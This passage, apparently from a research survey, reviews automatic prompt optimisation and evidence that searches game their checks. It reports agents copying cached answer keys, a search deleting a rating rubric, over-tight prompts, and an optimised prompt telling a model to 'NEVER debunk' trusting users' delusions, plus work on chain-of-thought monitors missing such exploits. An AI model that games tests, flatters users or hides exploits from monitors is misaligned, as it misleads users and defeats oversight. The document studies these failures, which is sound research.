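Here R is the average reward of the task model's answers to that rewrite. If two rewrites start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and λ is 0.5, the one with the higher reward ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other. A rewrite whose extra point comes from a mistake in the reward model gets the same boost as one that improves the answer.

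Trivedi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap. The limit is lower when the frozen model already answers much as the fine-tuned one would. It does not show that any gap must remain, and they leave a lower limit to future work. They also compare both methods in theory by the same learned reward, which is a proxy for what people want. If the reward model is wrong, closing the gap only reproduces the fine-tuned model's error.

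The experiments are small, with 100 samples for each of twelve combinations of models and datasets. GPT-4 compared answers produced with and without the prompt writer. Answers produced with it won more comparisons in eleven combinations and tied in the other. The largest margin was 67 wins to 23 losses. The smallest of the eleven was 46 to 37, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few samples.

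### Choosing a prompt for several answers

Many systems generate more than one answer to each question. Majority voting returns the most common answer, while best-of-N sampling scores N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Mahmud and colleagues show that the best prompt for single answers can be the wrong choice for either method.

They give an example with two questions. Prompt 1 gets the first question right 40% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Prompt 2 gets each right 62% of the time. Assume that all wrong answers to a question agree with one another. With three votes, a prompt that is right with probability p wins the vote with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The averages over the two questions are:

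| Answers per question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Voting pushes success rates above one half towards one and rates below one half towards zero. Prompt 1's success rate therefore rises only slightly on the question where it was already high and falls sharply on the other, while Prompt 2's rises on both.

Best-of-N sampling favours different prompts from single-answer sampling. Suppose a verifier picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. A prompt that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 0.5 however many answers the system draws. A prompt that solves each question one time in five scores 0.2 with a single answer and 0.89 with ten. A search that scored prompts on single answers would discard the second prompt.

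Mahmud and colleagues propose choosing the prompt and the number of answers together. Their method starts with every combination, tests them within a fixed budget and drops the worse half in each round. It selects from a fixed pool of prompts that another model wrote in advance, whereas GEPA rewrites prompts in an open-ended way. On six tasks, two of them synthetic, the method beat choosing the prompt alone by up to 50% in reward after costs, and beat choosing the prompt first and then the number of answers by up to 25%.

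On the maths and commonsense questions, the reward came from a verifier that checked for an exact match with the answer key. These results measure accuracy, which few people would call alignment. On the helpfulness and summarisation tasks, reward models both selected the winning answer and graded it. Drawing more answers gives such a system more chances to find one that the reward model overrates, and that overrating appears as a gain in the final score.

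### Constraints on the form of a reply

The most reliably scored gains are in instruction following. IFBench uses programs to check constraints such as answering only with "yes" or "no", or mentioning a word at least three times. Agrawal and colleagues used a two-step system in which the model answers the request, then rewrites the answer to fit the constraints. During the search, GEPA's feedback listed the constraints the reply had met and missed.

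The gains were only a few points, but more replies did satisfy the stated requirements, whether or not those replies were good.

The form of the answers also mattered in DeepSeek V4 Flash's gain on MATH-500. The prompt that Giummarra and colleagues obtained from GEPA includes instructions to give only the boxed final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals, as in the answer key. The median output fell from 515 tokens (word fragments) to 263. This prompt is better for someone who wants the answer quickly but not for a student who wants to see the working, and the score is the same for both.

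### Keeping private details from a stronger model

GEPA's largest gain on anything resembling a safety property is on PUPA, a privacy benchmark. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, built it from 901 real requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 that contain private details such as names and employers. The task is designed for a user who trusts a small local model but not a more capable commercial one. The local model rewrites the request without the private details, sends it to the commercial model, and uses the reply to write the final answer. In one example, the local model requests a paraphrase of a message about "a customer's attire" and leaves out the customer's name.

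GEPA's prompts raised the score by 11 points on Qwen3 8B and 16 on GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2 achieved much of the same improvement on GPT-4.1 Mini, gaining 13 points when it searched only over instructions and used no worked examples.

The score combines the quality of the answer with the leakage of private details. Li and colleagues measure both with an LLM judge. For quality, the judge decides whether the final answer is at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer. For leakage, it goes through a list of the private details in the request:

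leakage = details the judge finds in the rewritten request / details on the list

This is more objective than asking a judge whether a reply respects privacy, but it is not a strict verifier. A language model compiled the list, so a detail it overlooked can leak without affecting the score. Li and colleagues also limited the benchmark to explicit details and acknowledge that others, such as medical conditions, are harder to extract. In a test on 50 requests, the majority of human raters agreed with the judge's leakage count 86% of the time, and most of the judge's errors were false alarms. Agreement on quality was lower, at 65% to 71%.

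The combined score can also rise when privacy gets worse. Li and colleagues optimised their own prompts with MIPROv2, using quality minus leakage plus a term for well-formed requests. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, quality rose from 71.8 to 85.5 and leakage fell from 17.4% to 7.5%. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, quality rose from 41.2 to 58.0, but leakage also rose, from 27.8% to 39.3%. Quality minus leakage still went up, from 13.4 to 18.7, so a prompt that revealed more private information scored as an improvement. Agrawal and colleagues report only the combined score for GEPA, so it is unclear how much of its gain comes from better privacy.

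### Honesty, harm and refusal

Very little published work from 2025 or 2026 uses a strict verifier to make a model more honest, less harmful or better at refusing by changing only its prompt. The closest attempt is a GEPA run, described in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), that was meant to stop Qwen3 8B from endorsing users' actions more often than people do. Each reply scored 1 if it had the same endorsement label as a human reply to the same message, and 0 otherwise. After about 8,000 scored replies, GEPA had found no prompt better than the original. This was a single run on a small model, so it does not show that the approach can't work.

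Other work makes a model better at detecting errors, which does not necessarily make its own answers more honest. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports using GEPA to optimise a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 to check citations, scored against known labels. False alarms fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the share of bad citations caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on good and bad citations, rose from 70.2% to 76.1%. Whether the new prompt is better depends on how harmful a missed fabrication is compared with a false alarm. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) also optimises prompts for detecting hallucinations in computer code.

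Two projects deal more directly with harm and refusal, but neither optimises instructions using only the model's outputs. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) searches for harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, so it produces test questions rather than better instructions. *The Safety Operator* (2026) optimises safety instructions to block harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, but its objective depends on the model's internal workings, which a black-box user can't see.

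Researchers have trained model weights with a strict reward for one part of honesty, giving credit for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. The size of the credit matters a great deal. In *TruthRL* (2025), a positive reward for abstaining led the model to abstain too often, and a penalty led to more false answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", so on those problems even a wrong guess scores better than "I don't know". A separate reward for unanswerable questions favours abstaining.

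The same kind of scoring could guide a prompt search. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) already uses it in hand-written prompts, one of which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. To maximise its expected score, the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. With a penalty of −1, the threshold is 50%. Under that milder penalty, a task model that always answers and is right 40% of the time scores −0.2 on average. The prompt "Always reply 'I don't know'" scores 0, so the search would select it over the starting prompt, although it makes the model useless. A higher score would require a prompt that gets the model to abstain mainly on the questions it would get wrong.

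## The view that prompt search finds the verifier's mistakes

With a penalty for wrong answers, the prompt "Always reply 'I don't know'" can win a search because the score ignores usefulness. People who distrust verifier rewards expect this kind of result to be common, for the following reasons:

1. Every check leaves out part of what people want from an answer.
2. A search keeps any prompt that raises the score, whatever caused the rise.
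3. So if a prompt can raise the score by sacrificing something that the check leaves out, the search will keep it.

As Wahi describes it, the score then goes up while performance on the real task stalls or gets worse.

A defender of verifier rewards can accept that every check is incomplete and that searches such as GEPA select on score alone. The argument's weak point is its unstated assumption that the optimiser model will write a prompt that exploits the gap, and that this prompt will outscore prompts written for the intended task. A defender would deny this for many tasks. For example, a prompt that tells the model to skip reasoning gains nothing against an AIME answer key, because guesses almost never pass. Optimiser models also tend to write sensible instructions, so a search might run for a long time without trying "Reply with three lines, each containing only a hyphen".

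Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a strong enough search tends to satisfy the reward instead of the real goal if the reward is learnable and easier to satisfy. On this account, the two sides disagree about how often exploiting the reward is easier than making a real improvement, and only evidence from actual searches can settle that.

### What instruction checks leave out

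The claim that checks are incomplete is easy to support for instruction following. IFEval and IFBench attach constraints to a request and score only the constraints. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, points out that neither score reflects performance on the main task and reports that reinforcement learning exploits this omission.

Yoon and colleagues had three LLM judges rate how well leading commercial and open models answered the requests in IFBench. The ratings were high when the models received the request alone and lower when a constraint was added. They fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

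They then used the constraint checks as the reward for training three small models, two of which they trained both with and without reasoning before the answer. Across these five set-ups, the average pass rate on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while an LLM judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, the rating fell more, by 2.05 points. This fits the argument, because the lost quality should appear in the new passes.

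Yoon and colleagues also tried adding a second reward, meant to measure quality, for replies to which the original model assigned a high probability given only the request. This created another gap between reward and quality, because the models learned to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict and so received a high probability.

The training experiments changed the models' weights. They show that models can gain reward by exploiting what constraint checks miss, but a prompt search might not find a way to do this.

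### Over-tight prompts in PrefPO

The most detailed count of gaming in optimised prompts comes from the PrefPO study of March 2026. Singhal and colleagues took IFEval's 541 prompts and kept the 148 on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 tries. They call this set IFEval-Hard. Each prompt is a complete request, such as a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a set phrase as its last line. The search therefore rewrote each request separately, and did not look for one set of instructions to cover them all. It worked as follows:

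1. The pool starts with the original request and a variant written by GPT-4.1.
2. The program draws two prompts from the pool, and GPT-4o answers each.
3. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, reads the two answers and a written list of the constraints, but not the prompts. It picks the better answer and explains what the other one lacks.
4. GPT-5 then rewrites the losing prompt using this feedback, and the new version joins the pool.
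5. After 15 rounds, the search returns the first prompt whose answers pass IFEval's programmatic checks 20 times out of 20. If there is none, it returns the prompt with the highest pass rate.

For comparison, they ran TextGrad for 15 rounds with GPT-5 as the critic and chose its final prompts in the same way. They also tested PrefPO-Minimal, which instructs the optimiser model to change the prompt as little as possible. They then used GPT-4.1 as a separate judge to check for prompt hacking.

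| Method | Prompts that passed 20 out of 20 | Average pass rate | Prompts flagged for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | None, by selection | – | 12.8% |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

TextGrad leads PrefPO by three prompts out of 148 in the first column, which could easily be chance. The difference in flagged prompts is far too large to be chance.

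Singhal and colleagues define prompt hacking as producing prompts that "game evaluation criteria in undesirable ways". In one of their examples, the original request is for at least 50 sentences, but TextGrad's prompt specifies exactly 65. In another, the optimised prompt bans words that the request allowed.

The way the search picks its final prompt probably encourages such margins. A prompt that works 95% of the time passes 20 checks in a row only about 36% of the time. If GPT-4o sometimes miscounts its sentences, asking for 65 instead of 50 makes a failure much less likely.

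TextGrad's prompt for the coffee-shop poem is 4,002 characters long. The verifier checks for a set phrase at the end, but the prompt bans quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions and accented letters throughout the poem. It also includes a line of Python that tests whether the reply ends with the phrase, as a checking program might. PrefPO's prompt for the same poem is 350 characters long and also passed every time, so most of TextGrad's restrictions were unnecessary.

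### What the PrefPO figures can support

In PrefPO, an LLM judge guided the rewriting, and the programmatic checks were used only afterwards, to choose the final prompt and measure its pass rate. Singhal and colleagues describe the quality judgments as "entirely LLM-determined" in their summary of the project. The PrefPO code has an option to show the judge whether each answer passed, but the instructions printed in the paper give the judge only the answers and the constraints.

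The judge was a reasonable stand-in for the programs. It preferred the prompt with the better pass rate 82% of the time, counting ties as correct. But in this study an LLM judge gave feedback and a verifier then made the selection. A search driven by verifier scores alone might produce more or fewer over-tight prompts.

Moreover, the verifier made no mistake in the 65-sentence example, since an answer with 65 sentences does have at least 50. The check does not measure whether the user wanted the extra length. The example therefore supports the claim that searches exploit what a check leaves out, but it does not show a search getting a wrong answer marked as right.

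The hacking figures come from GPT-4.1 alone. It judged each prompt three times, and Singhal and colleagues took the majority verdict. All three verdicts agreed for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, so the judge was consistent, but nobody checked whether it was right. The study's 16 human raters scored readability and similar qualities, not hacking, and saw prompts for only ten of the requests.

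The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised requests. One of them is for start-up ideas for developing regions and includes a requirement that the response be in English. No check covers the language, so the judge treated this requirement as a needless restriction. Singhal and colleagues therefore advise readers to trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute rates.

Prompt length probably accounts for some of the gap between 85.8% and 37.2%. The judge has to go through a prompt line by line and fail it for any restriction on form that the criteria don't require. In one worked example, a prompt fails because it forbids the closing phrase anywhere else in the reply. A longer prompt has more lines that could break this rule, and TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, against 4.7 times for PrefPO's. But the judge's instructions don't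 cover restrictions on content, so it could pass a prompt that made the answers much worse.

Singhal and colleagues write that these hacks lower the quality of the answers, but they did not measure quality. A reader may like a story of 65 sentences as much as one of 50. Biddulph and Carroll define reward hacking as requiring the true reward to fall, and we can't tell from the study how many of the flagged prompts meet that definition.

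They were also comparing their own method, PrefPO, with a rival's, using a definition and a judge's rubric they wrote themselves. They suggest PrefPO games the criteria less because comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, and because only the losing prompt changes in each round. They did not test either explanation.

PrefPO-Minimal, which limits the edits, reduced the flagged share from 37% to 31%, but it also reduced the share of prompts with a perfect record from 82.4% to 75.7%. Part of PrefPO's gain may therefore depend on added restrictions, though a limit on edits would also block some useful changes.

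### Shortcuts that selection finds by accident

A search can keep an exploit that arose by accident. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a search over guidelines that a second model follows when it writes prompts. Without a safeguard, the search drifted towards guidelines that produced prompts containing the reference answer. None of the guidelines included an instruction to copy the answer, but the second model sometimes leaked it by mistake. Those prompts scored well, and the search credited whichever guidelines were in use. This is good evidence that a search keeps a prompt whatever caused its score to rise.

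A search can also exploit the mix of questions. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) analyses an optimised prompt for logic puzzles, whose answers can be "yes", "no" or "unknown". The prompt includes an instruction never to answer "unknown", which the optimiser first wrote after a batch in which the model had given that answer every time. "Unknown" is rarely the right answer, so the ban raises the overall score even if every label is correct, although the model then gets the few "unknown" puzzles wrong. The paper calls this prevalence hacking. On a different mix of puzzles, the optimised prompt could do worse than the original.

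Fixed tests have similar gaps when a search writes programs instead of prompts. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote rules for which items to remove from a computer's cache, and a simulator scored them. After 50 rounds, the best rules appeared to beat a first-in, first-out rule by 3% to 5.1%. Some of that improvement came from programs that under-reported how much bookkeeping data they used. Programs with memory bugs also passed, because the tests ran only a few of the possible paths through the code. The scoring used no LLM judge, so persuasive writing can't explain the errors. However, *Vulcan* is weaker evidence about prompt search, because a program has more ways to interfere with its own measurement than a prompt does.

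### Failures in working systems

Wahi's evidence, published in September 2026, comes from running prompt optimisers in production for several months. The systems reviewed contracts, checked policy compliance and rated code quality. Wahi lists eleven kinds of evaluation failure, and the four below matter most for this argument. The harness is the software that runs the tests and collects the scores.

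| What happened | Effect on the score | Effect on the real task | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents copied cached answers | 100%, against 68.1% in a clean run | No improvement | Harness |
| The prompt added vocabulary that the judge favoured | 23.1% to 80.0% | No better at finding defects | LLM judge |
| The search deleted a rating rubric | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | No usable ratings | Harness |
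| The search removed correct tax rules | Closer agreement with the labels | Missed a real violation | Labels |

The cached answers were discovered in a set of 47 contract cases, where the agents could read files and the workspace contained earlier test results, including the expected answers. The agents opened those files and copied the expected text. They passed all 47 cases, compared with 32 under clean conditions, with no file access and the old results removed. The same thing happened in five other suites, where agents passed between 35.3% and 88.9% of cases under clean conditions and 100% in every run that exploited the cached answers.

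The agents' perfect scores showed that they had seen the answer key. One of the 47 cases mistakenly required them to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and no agent would have reached that answer by analysing the case honestly.

This case is weaker evidence about prompt search than it appears from the figures. The agents found the files while they were answering, and Wahi does not attribute the behaviour to an optimised prompt. The more relevant evidence is that, on three occasions, automatic safeguards blocked a proposed prompt revision because it told the agent to read files or run commands. Prompt search could have found the exploit through such a revision if the files had still been there.

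In the vocabulary case, an LLM judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations more than tripled, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

Two details complicate this result. In another case, the same kind of judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. Some of the explanations that failed at first may therefore have been sound, and the new vocabulary may only have helped the judge to recognise them. The two percentages also cover different sets of cases, unless Wahi combined several suites. The suites that score explanations have at most 19 cases each, and in a suite of that size 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% is possible only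 with 5, 10 or 15 cases. The true size of the jump is therefore uncertain.

The rubric case came from an early prototype that optimised the prompt of an LLM judge. The judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the search tried to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, and the harness assigned a default rating of 3 wherever one was missing.

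A default rating of 3 can have a lower average error than a judge that reads the code. Suppose the reference ratings for four codebases are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's errors are 2, 1, 2 and 0, an average of 1.25. The default rating's errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. In Wahi's system the difference was much smaller, but it was enough for the search to promote the broken prompt. Of the four cases, this one is the closest to a strict verifier because, although the model being optimised was a judge, its score came from simple arithmetic against fixed ratings.

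In the tax case, a bug in the software that imported the human reviewers' decisions caused it to label a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the agent correctly reported this. Because the label was wrong, the report counted as a false alarm, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt to prevent another. An exact-match verifier with the same label would have rewarded the same change. Feedback can also come from an attacker. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that manipulated feedback can steer a prompt optimiser towards harmful prompts.

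Wahi concludes that an LLM judge should only advise, and that the final decision should follow fixed rules. But the judge caused the error only in the vocabulary case. Replacing it with a fixed rule would not have hidden the cached files or corrected the default rating or the tax label. A reward depends on the labels and the harness as well as the rule, and a search can exploit an error in any of them.

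Fixed rules failed in Wahi's systems too. When an agent had to quote the part of a contract that broke a policy, a program compared the quotation with a reference passage:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

An answer passed if the overlap between the quoted text and the reference passage was at least 0.5. If the passage has 40 words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 0.45 and a correct answer fails. Agents, like human reviewers, often quote this way. Wahi does not report that a search exploited this rule, but instructing the agent to quote more text than necessary would probably improve the score.

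### How much weight the production cases can bear

Wahi is the sole author. The systems are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the work. All the models came from one family. Each pass rate comes from a single run, although repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and in the smallest, one case changes the pass rate by 11 percentage points. These limits matter little for the jump from 68.1% to 100%, which has a recorded cause, but more for the fall in average error from 0.96 to 0.92.

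The account of the deleted rubric is also inconsistent. In the main description, the search promoted the broken prompt and only a human audit caught it, but a later table lists the same incident among the revisions that automatic checks rejected.

Failures of this kind do not appear to be the normal outcome in Wahi's own records. The automatic checks intervened 13 times in about 50 rounds of optimisation, and six of those interventions reversed revisions that had lowered the measured score, which is ordinary trial and error. The run on the largest suite finished without any intervention. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to only two more cases, and an LLM judge scored both groups, so the run is weak evidence of a real improvement.

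None of this evidence shows how often prompt searches exploit strict verifiers. Wahi found the failures while doing other work, not by looking for them systematically. Experiments like Biddulph and Carroll's, which use deliberately exploitable rewards, can show what a search does when an exploit is available, but not how often ordinary verifiers are exploitable.

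## The view that exploits written in a prompt can be read and removed

Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA rewards that favoured bad behaviour and examined the prompts it produced. They argue that a prompt search stores an exploit in about a page of text, whereas reinforcement learning stores it in billions of weights. A developer can read the prompt before using it and delete any line that tells the model to cheat.

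The usual way to look for cheating in a trained model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. But some models write no reasoning, and a model can use a simple trick, such as agreeing with the user, without mentioning it. Each chain of thought also covers only one question, so someone who reads thousands may still miss what the model does on rare inputs. A developer who does find cheating this way has no text to edit, because the behaviour is in the model's weights.

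Cheating learned in the weights can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Runs that learned to cheat also scored worse on tests of unrelated misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, while runs that never learned to cheat did not. A prompt search does not change the weights, so removing the prompt removes whatever the model gained from the search. But Jose and Stastny did not test optimised prompts, and a prompt that encourages cheating might still affect other behaviour while it is in use.

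### Three rewards with a built-in exploit

Biddulph and Carroll's first environment, Hinted MMLU, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as fake grading code that names it. The proxy reward is 1 for the hinted answer on those questions and for the correct answer on the rest. The true reward is 1 only for correct answers. A program checks the model's answer letter against an answer key, so the proxy is a strict verifier, but the key is wrong for half the questions. A model that followed every hint and got 80% of the other questions right would have a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.4.

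In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users describe a delusion, such as that the streetlights are watching them, and ask whether it is true. Notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The proxy reward scores replies to trusting users by how fully they agree with the delusion. It scores replies to sceptical users on five good qualities, including empathy and a more realistic explanation, and deducts points for agreeing. The true reward applies the standard for sceptical users to everyone. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, assigns both rewards.

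Word Chain asks the model to connect two words through set phrases, as "step up your game" connects "step" and "game". The model must then list reasons why each link might be invalid. GPT-5-mini reads the whole reply and scores the chain. A valid chain of two words scores 1, each extra word costs 0.1, and a single invalid link reduces the score to 0. A model that admits to a weak link therefore risks losing everything. The true reward removes this incentive:

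true reward = (chain score with the commentary removed + self-critique score) / 2

The self-critique score is 1 if GPT-5 finds at least one criticism that the model does not immediately take back, and 0 otherwise.

The task model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were the optimiser models in separate runs. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train the weights of the same Qwen model on each proxy reward. GEPA was limited to 1,000 scored answers per run, while reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the task model. Reinforcement learning usually reached a higher proxy reward, and in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched it.

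### How often the prompt states the exploit

The highest-scoring prompt for Targeted Sycophancy sorts users into believers and sceptics. Its rule for believers begins "NEVER debunk, doubt, or offer 'psychological explanations'". With this prompt, the proxy reward was 0.83 and the true reward was 0.46. The model endorsed the delusions of trusting users 92% of the time. Anyone who read the prompt would see the problem without the scores.

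To find out how typical this is, Biddulph and Carroll collected replies in which the model had hacked. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether either the optimised prompt or the trained model's chain of thought stated an intention to use the exploit. Two people checked a sample of the LLM judges' labels, including those for whether a reply was a hack. They agreed with the judges on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%.

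Their labels give a rough breakdown by environment. Each cell below shows how many of 15 texts stated the exploit, according to the first and second labeller.

| Environment | Optimised prompts | Chains of thought after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 15 and 15 | 12 and 11 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 11 and 11 | 1 and 4 |
| Word Chain | 8 and 7 | 0 and 0 |

The samples are small, and about half the texts come from models that hacked less than 60% of the time. Prompts do better in every row, but the gap is narrowest in Hinted MMLU, the only environment with a strict verifier. The evidence for a large advantage therefore comes from the two environments with LLM judges. In Hinted MMLU, Qwen tended to mention the hints even before training, whether or not it followed them, so its chains of thought were unusually informative. Biddulph and Carroll think this makes their results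 understate the advantage of prompts.

The size of the gap also depends on which model judges the chains of thought. When Biddulph and Carroll had Claude Opus 5 repeat a sample of GPT-5's decisions, its decisions differed from GPT-5's on 4.2% of prompts and 18.0% of chains of thought. Chains of thought are often ambiguous. In one, the model wrote that the user favoured answer A, tried to work out why, and then gave A without saying that the user's opinion was the reason. For Targeted Sycophancy models that hacked at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 found the exploit in 45% of chains of thought. If Claude Opus 5's decisions are correct, the figure is about 75%.

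Independent evidence suggests that chains of thought can hide exploits of strict rules too. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that came from fixed calculations and contradicted the models' instructions. One reward favoured replies that exceeded the word limit in the prompt, and another favoured code that passed some tests but failed others. A language model reading the chains of thought flagged only 18% of the replies that exploited the rewards. On the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then exceeded it, sometimes by a factor of three.

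Yan and Hewitt then had a language model guess what each reward encouraged, and put that description into the prompt during training. The models began to discuss the reward openly, and detection improved by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Although this experiment changed the models' weights rather than optimising prompts, it supports the idea that a model is more likely to mention an exploit when its prompt does.

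Prompts may not reveal complicated exploits any better than chains of thought do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that chains of thought often reveal hacks that take several steps of reasoning but often miss simple ones. Biddulph and Carroll chose simple exploits for this reason. They expect prompts to be about as informative as chains of thought for complicated exploits.

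A prompt can also state an exploit that the model doesn't use. In Hinted MMLU, GPT-5 flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that led to little hacking (54%), compared with 4% and 5% of such prompts in the other environments. Most of the 30 told the model to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, but the user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and Qwen often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll tested one of these prompts without the user's instruction, the proxy reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. The flags are false alarms about Qwen's behaviour, but a developer would probably want to see them, because a model that followed the prompt instead of the user would have hacked.

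### Shortening and sanitising

Reading a prompt is less useful when it is long and most of its lines have no effect. TextGrad's prompts were many times the length of the originals, and Singhal and colleagues also found that existing methods can produce prompts in which 34% of the content is repetitive.

Biddulph and Carroll shorten prompts with a second search. Gemini 3 Pro divides the prompt into removable pieces, such as sentences and list items. Over 20 rounds, it proposes sets of pieces to cut, and a program scores the remaining prompt. The output is a set of prompts of different lengths, each with the highest proxy reward found at that length or shorter.

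For each of three tasks, the table shows the highest-scoring prompt and the shortest version that kept at least 90% of the prompt's proxy reward. The Hinted MMLU row is for the hints that use fake grading code.

| Environment | Hacking rate | True reward | Proxy reward | Proxy reward, shortened | Characters | Characters, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 98% | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 742 | 208 |
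| Targeted Sycophancy | 92% | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 3,537 | 1,927 |
| Word Chain | 92% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1,787 | 663 |

Shortening a prompt does not make it safer, because the cuts are meant to preserve the same flawed reward. In Targeted Sycophancy, every shortened prompt that wasn't empty still stated the exploit. Shortening does help readers, who can be more confident that each remaining line affects the score. Biddulph and Carroll report only the proxy reward for shortened prompts, so we can't tell whether the cuts also removed advice that helped with the real task.

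Sanitising is meant to remove the exploit from a prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, standing in for a human editor, receives the prompt and a description of the exploit, and deletes only what would encourage it. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt told the model to affirm the beliefs of trusting users and to reject those of sceptical users with compassion. After sanitising, it told the model to reject such beliefs with compassion whoever held them. Sanitising reduced one Hinted MMLU prompt to a single instruction about answer format, which suggests that the search had found little else of use.

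In all three environments, sanitising lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. The Word Chain figures, averaged over runs, also include a test in which the sanitiser received no description of the exploit, only a general definition of hacking as raising the score through a flaw in the evaluation.

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate | Chain score without commentary |
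|---|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0% | 0.25 |
| Sanitised, exploit described | 0.492 | 24.7% | 0.23 |
| Sanitised, general definition | 0.412 | 43.4% | 0.26 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In Word Chain, a reply counts as a hack if it contains no valid criticism, so the average self-critique score is 1 minus the hacking rate. For the first row, the chain score is 2 × 0.392 − 0.530, or about 0.25.

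The whole improvement in true reward therefore came from the model criticising its own work again. The chains were about as good as before, which fits Biddulph and Carroll's claim that sanitising keeps the useful parts of a prompt. However, GEPA had generally lowered the true reward, so at least part of the rise only reverses that drop. About a quarter of the replies still contained no honest criticism.

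The best Word Chain prompt had a true reward of 0.24 and a hacking rate of 92%. By the same calculation, its chains would score about 0.40 without commentary. The proxy reward was 0.63, so confident commentary, in which the model called every link valid, added about 0.23 to the judge's score.

With the general definition, sanitising worked about as well as before in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but it did almost nothing in Word Chain. The sanitiser left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it lacked the information that every user asks for a critique. Biddulph and Carroll think a person who knew the task would do better. This is plausible, but they did not test human editors.

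An editor has to know what users want as well as what the prompt contains. The PlanBench line "extra moves cost nothing" is readable, but an editor can't tell from it whether the user cares about the number of moves. An overcautious editor can remove too much. The judge that Singhal and colleagues used to find prompt hacking also flagged some of the original requests, so an editor who followed it would have deleted instructions that were part of the task.

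### Searches that were not told to look for exploits

Biddulph and Carroll tested four versions of GEPA, and in three of them they told the optimiser model to write reward-hacking strategies into the prompt. Most of the prompts in their study come from these three versions. They added the instruction because the optimiser models seemed reluctant to propose such strategies, probably because of their safety training.

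In two of those three versions, the optimiser model also received answers from a copy of Qwen already trained on the same reward. In Word Chain, this raised the final proxy reward by 0.177 on average. Using these answers requires the long training run that GEPA is supposed to avoid, so the method is more useful for finding out what a trained model has learned than for saving money. All three prompts in the table of shortened prompts came from searches that used such answers.

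A search told to write down exploits will probably state them more plainly than one that finds them by chance, so the plain GEPA runs are the best guide to what an ordinary developer would see. In Hinted MMLU, these runs were almost indistinguishable from the others. The other two environments provide very little evidence, because only one of nine plain runs in each reached a hacking rate above 60%. In Word Chain, GPT-5 found the exploit in that run's prompts for 32% of the replies that hacked, compared with 93% for searches that asked for exploits and 1% for chains of thought, at similar hacking rates.

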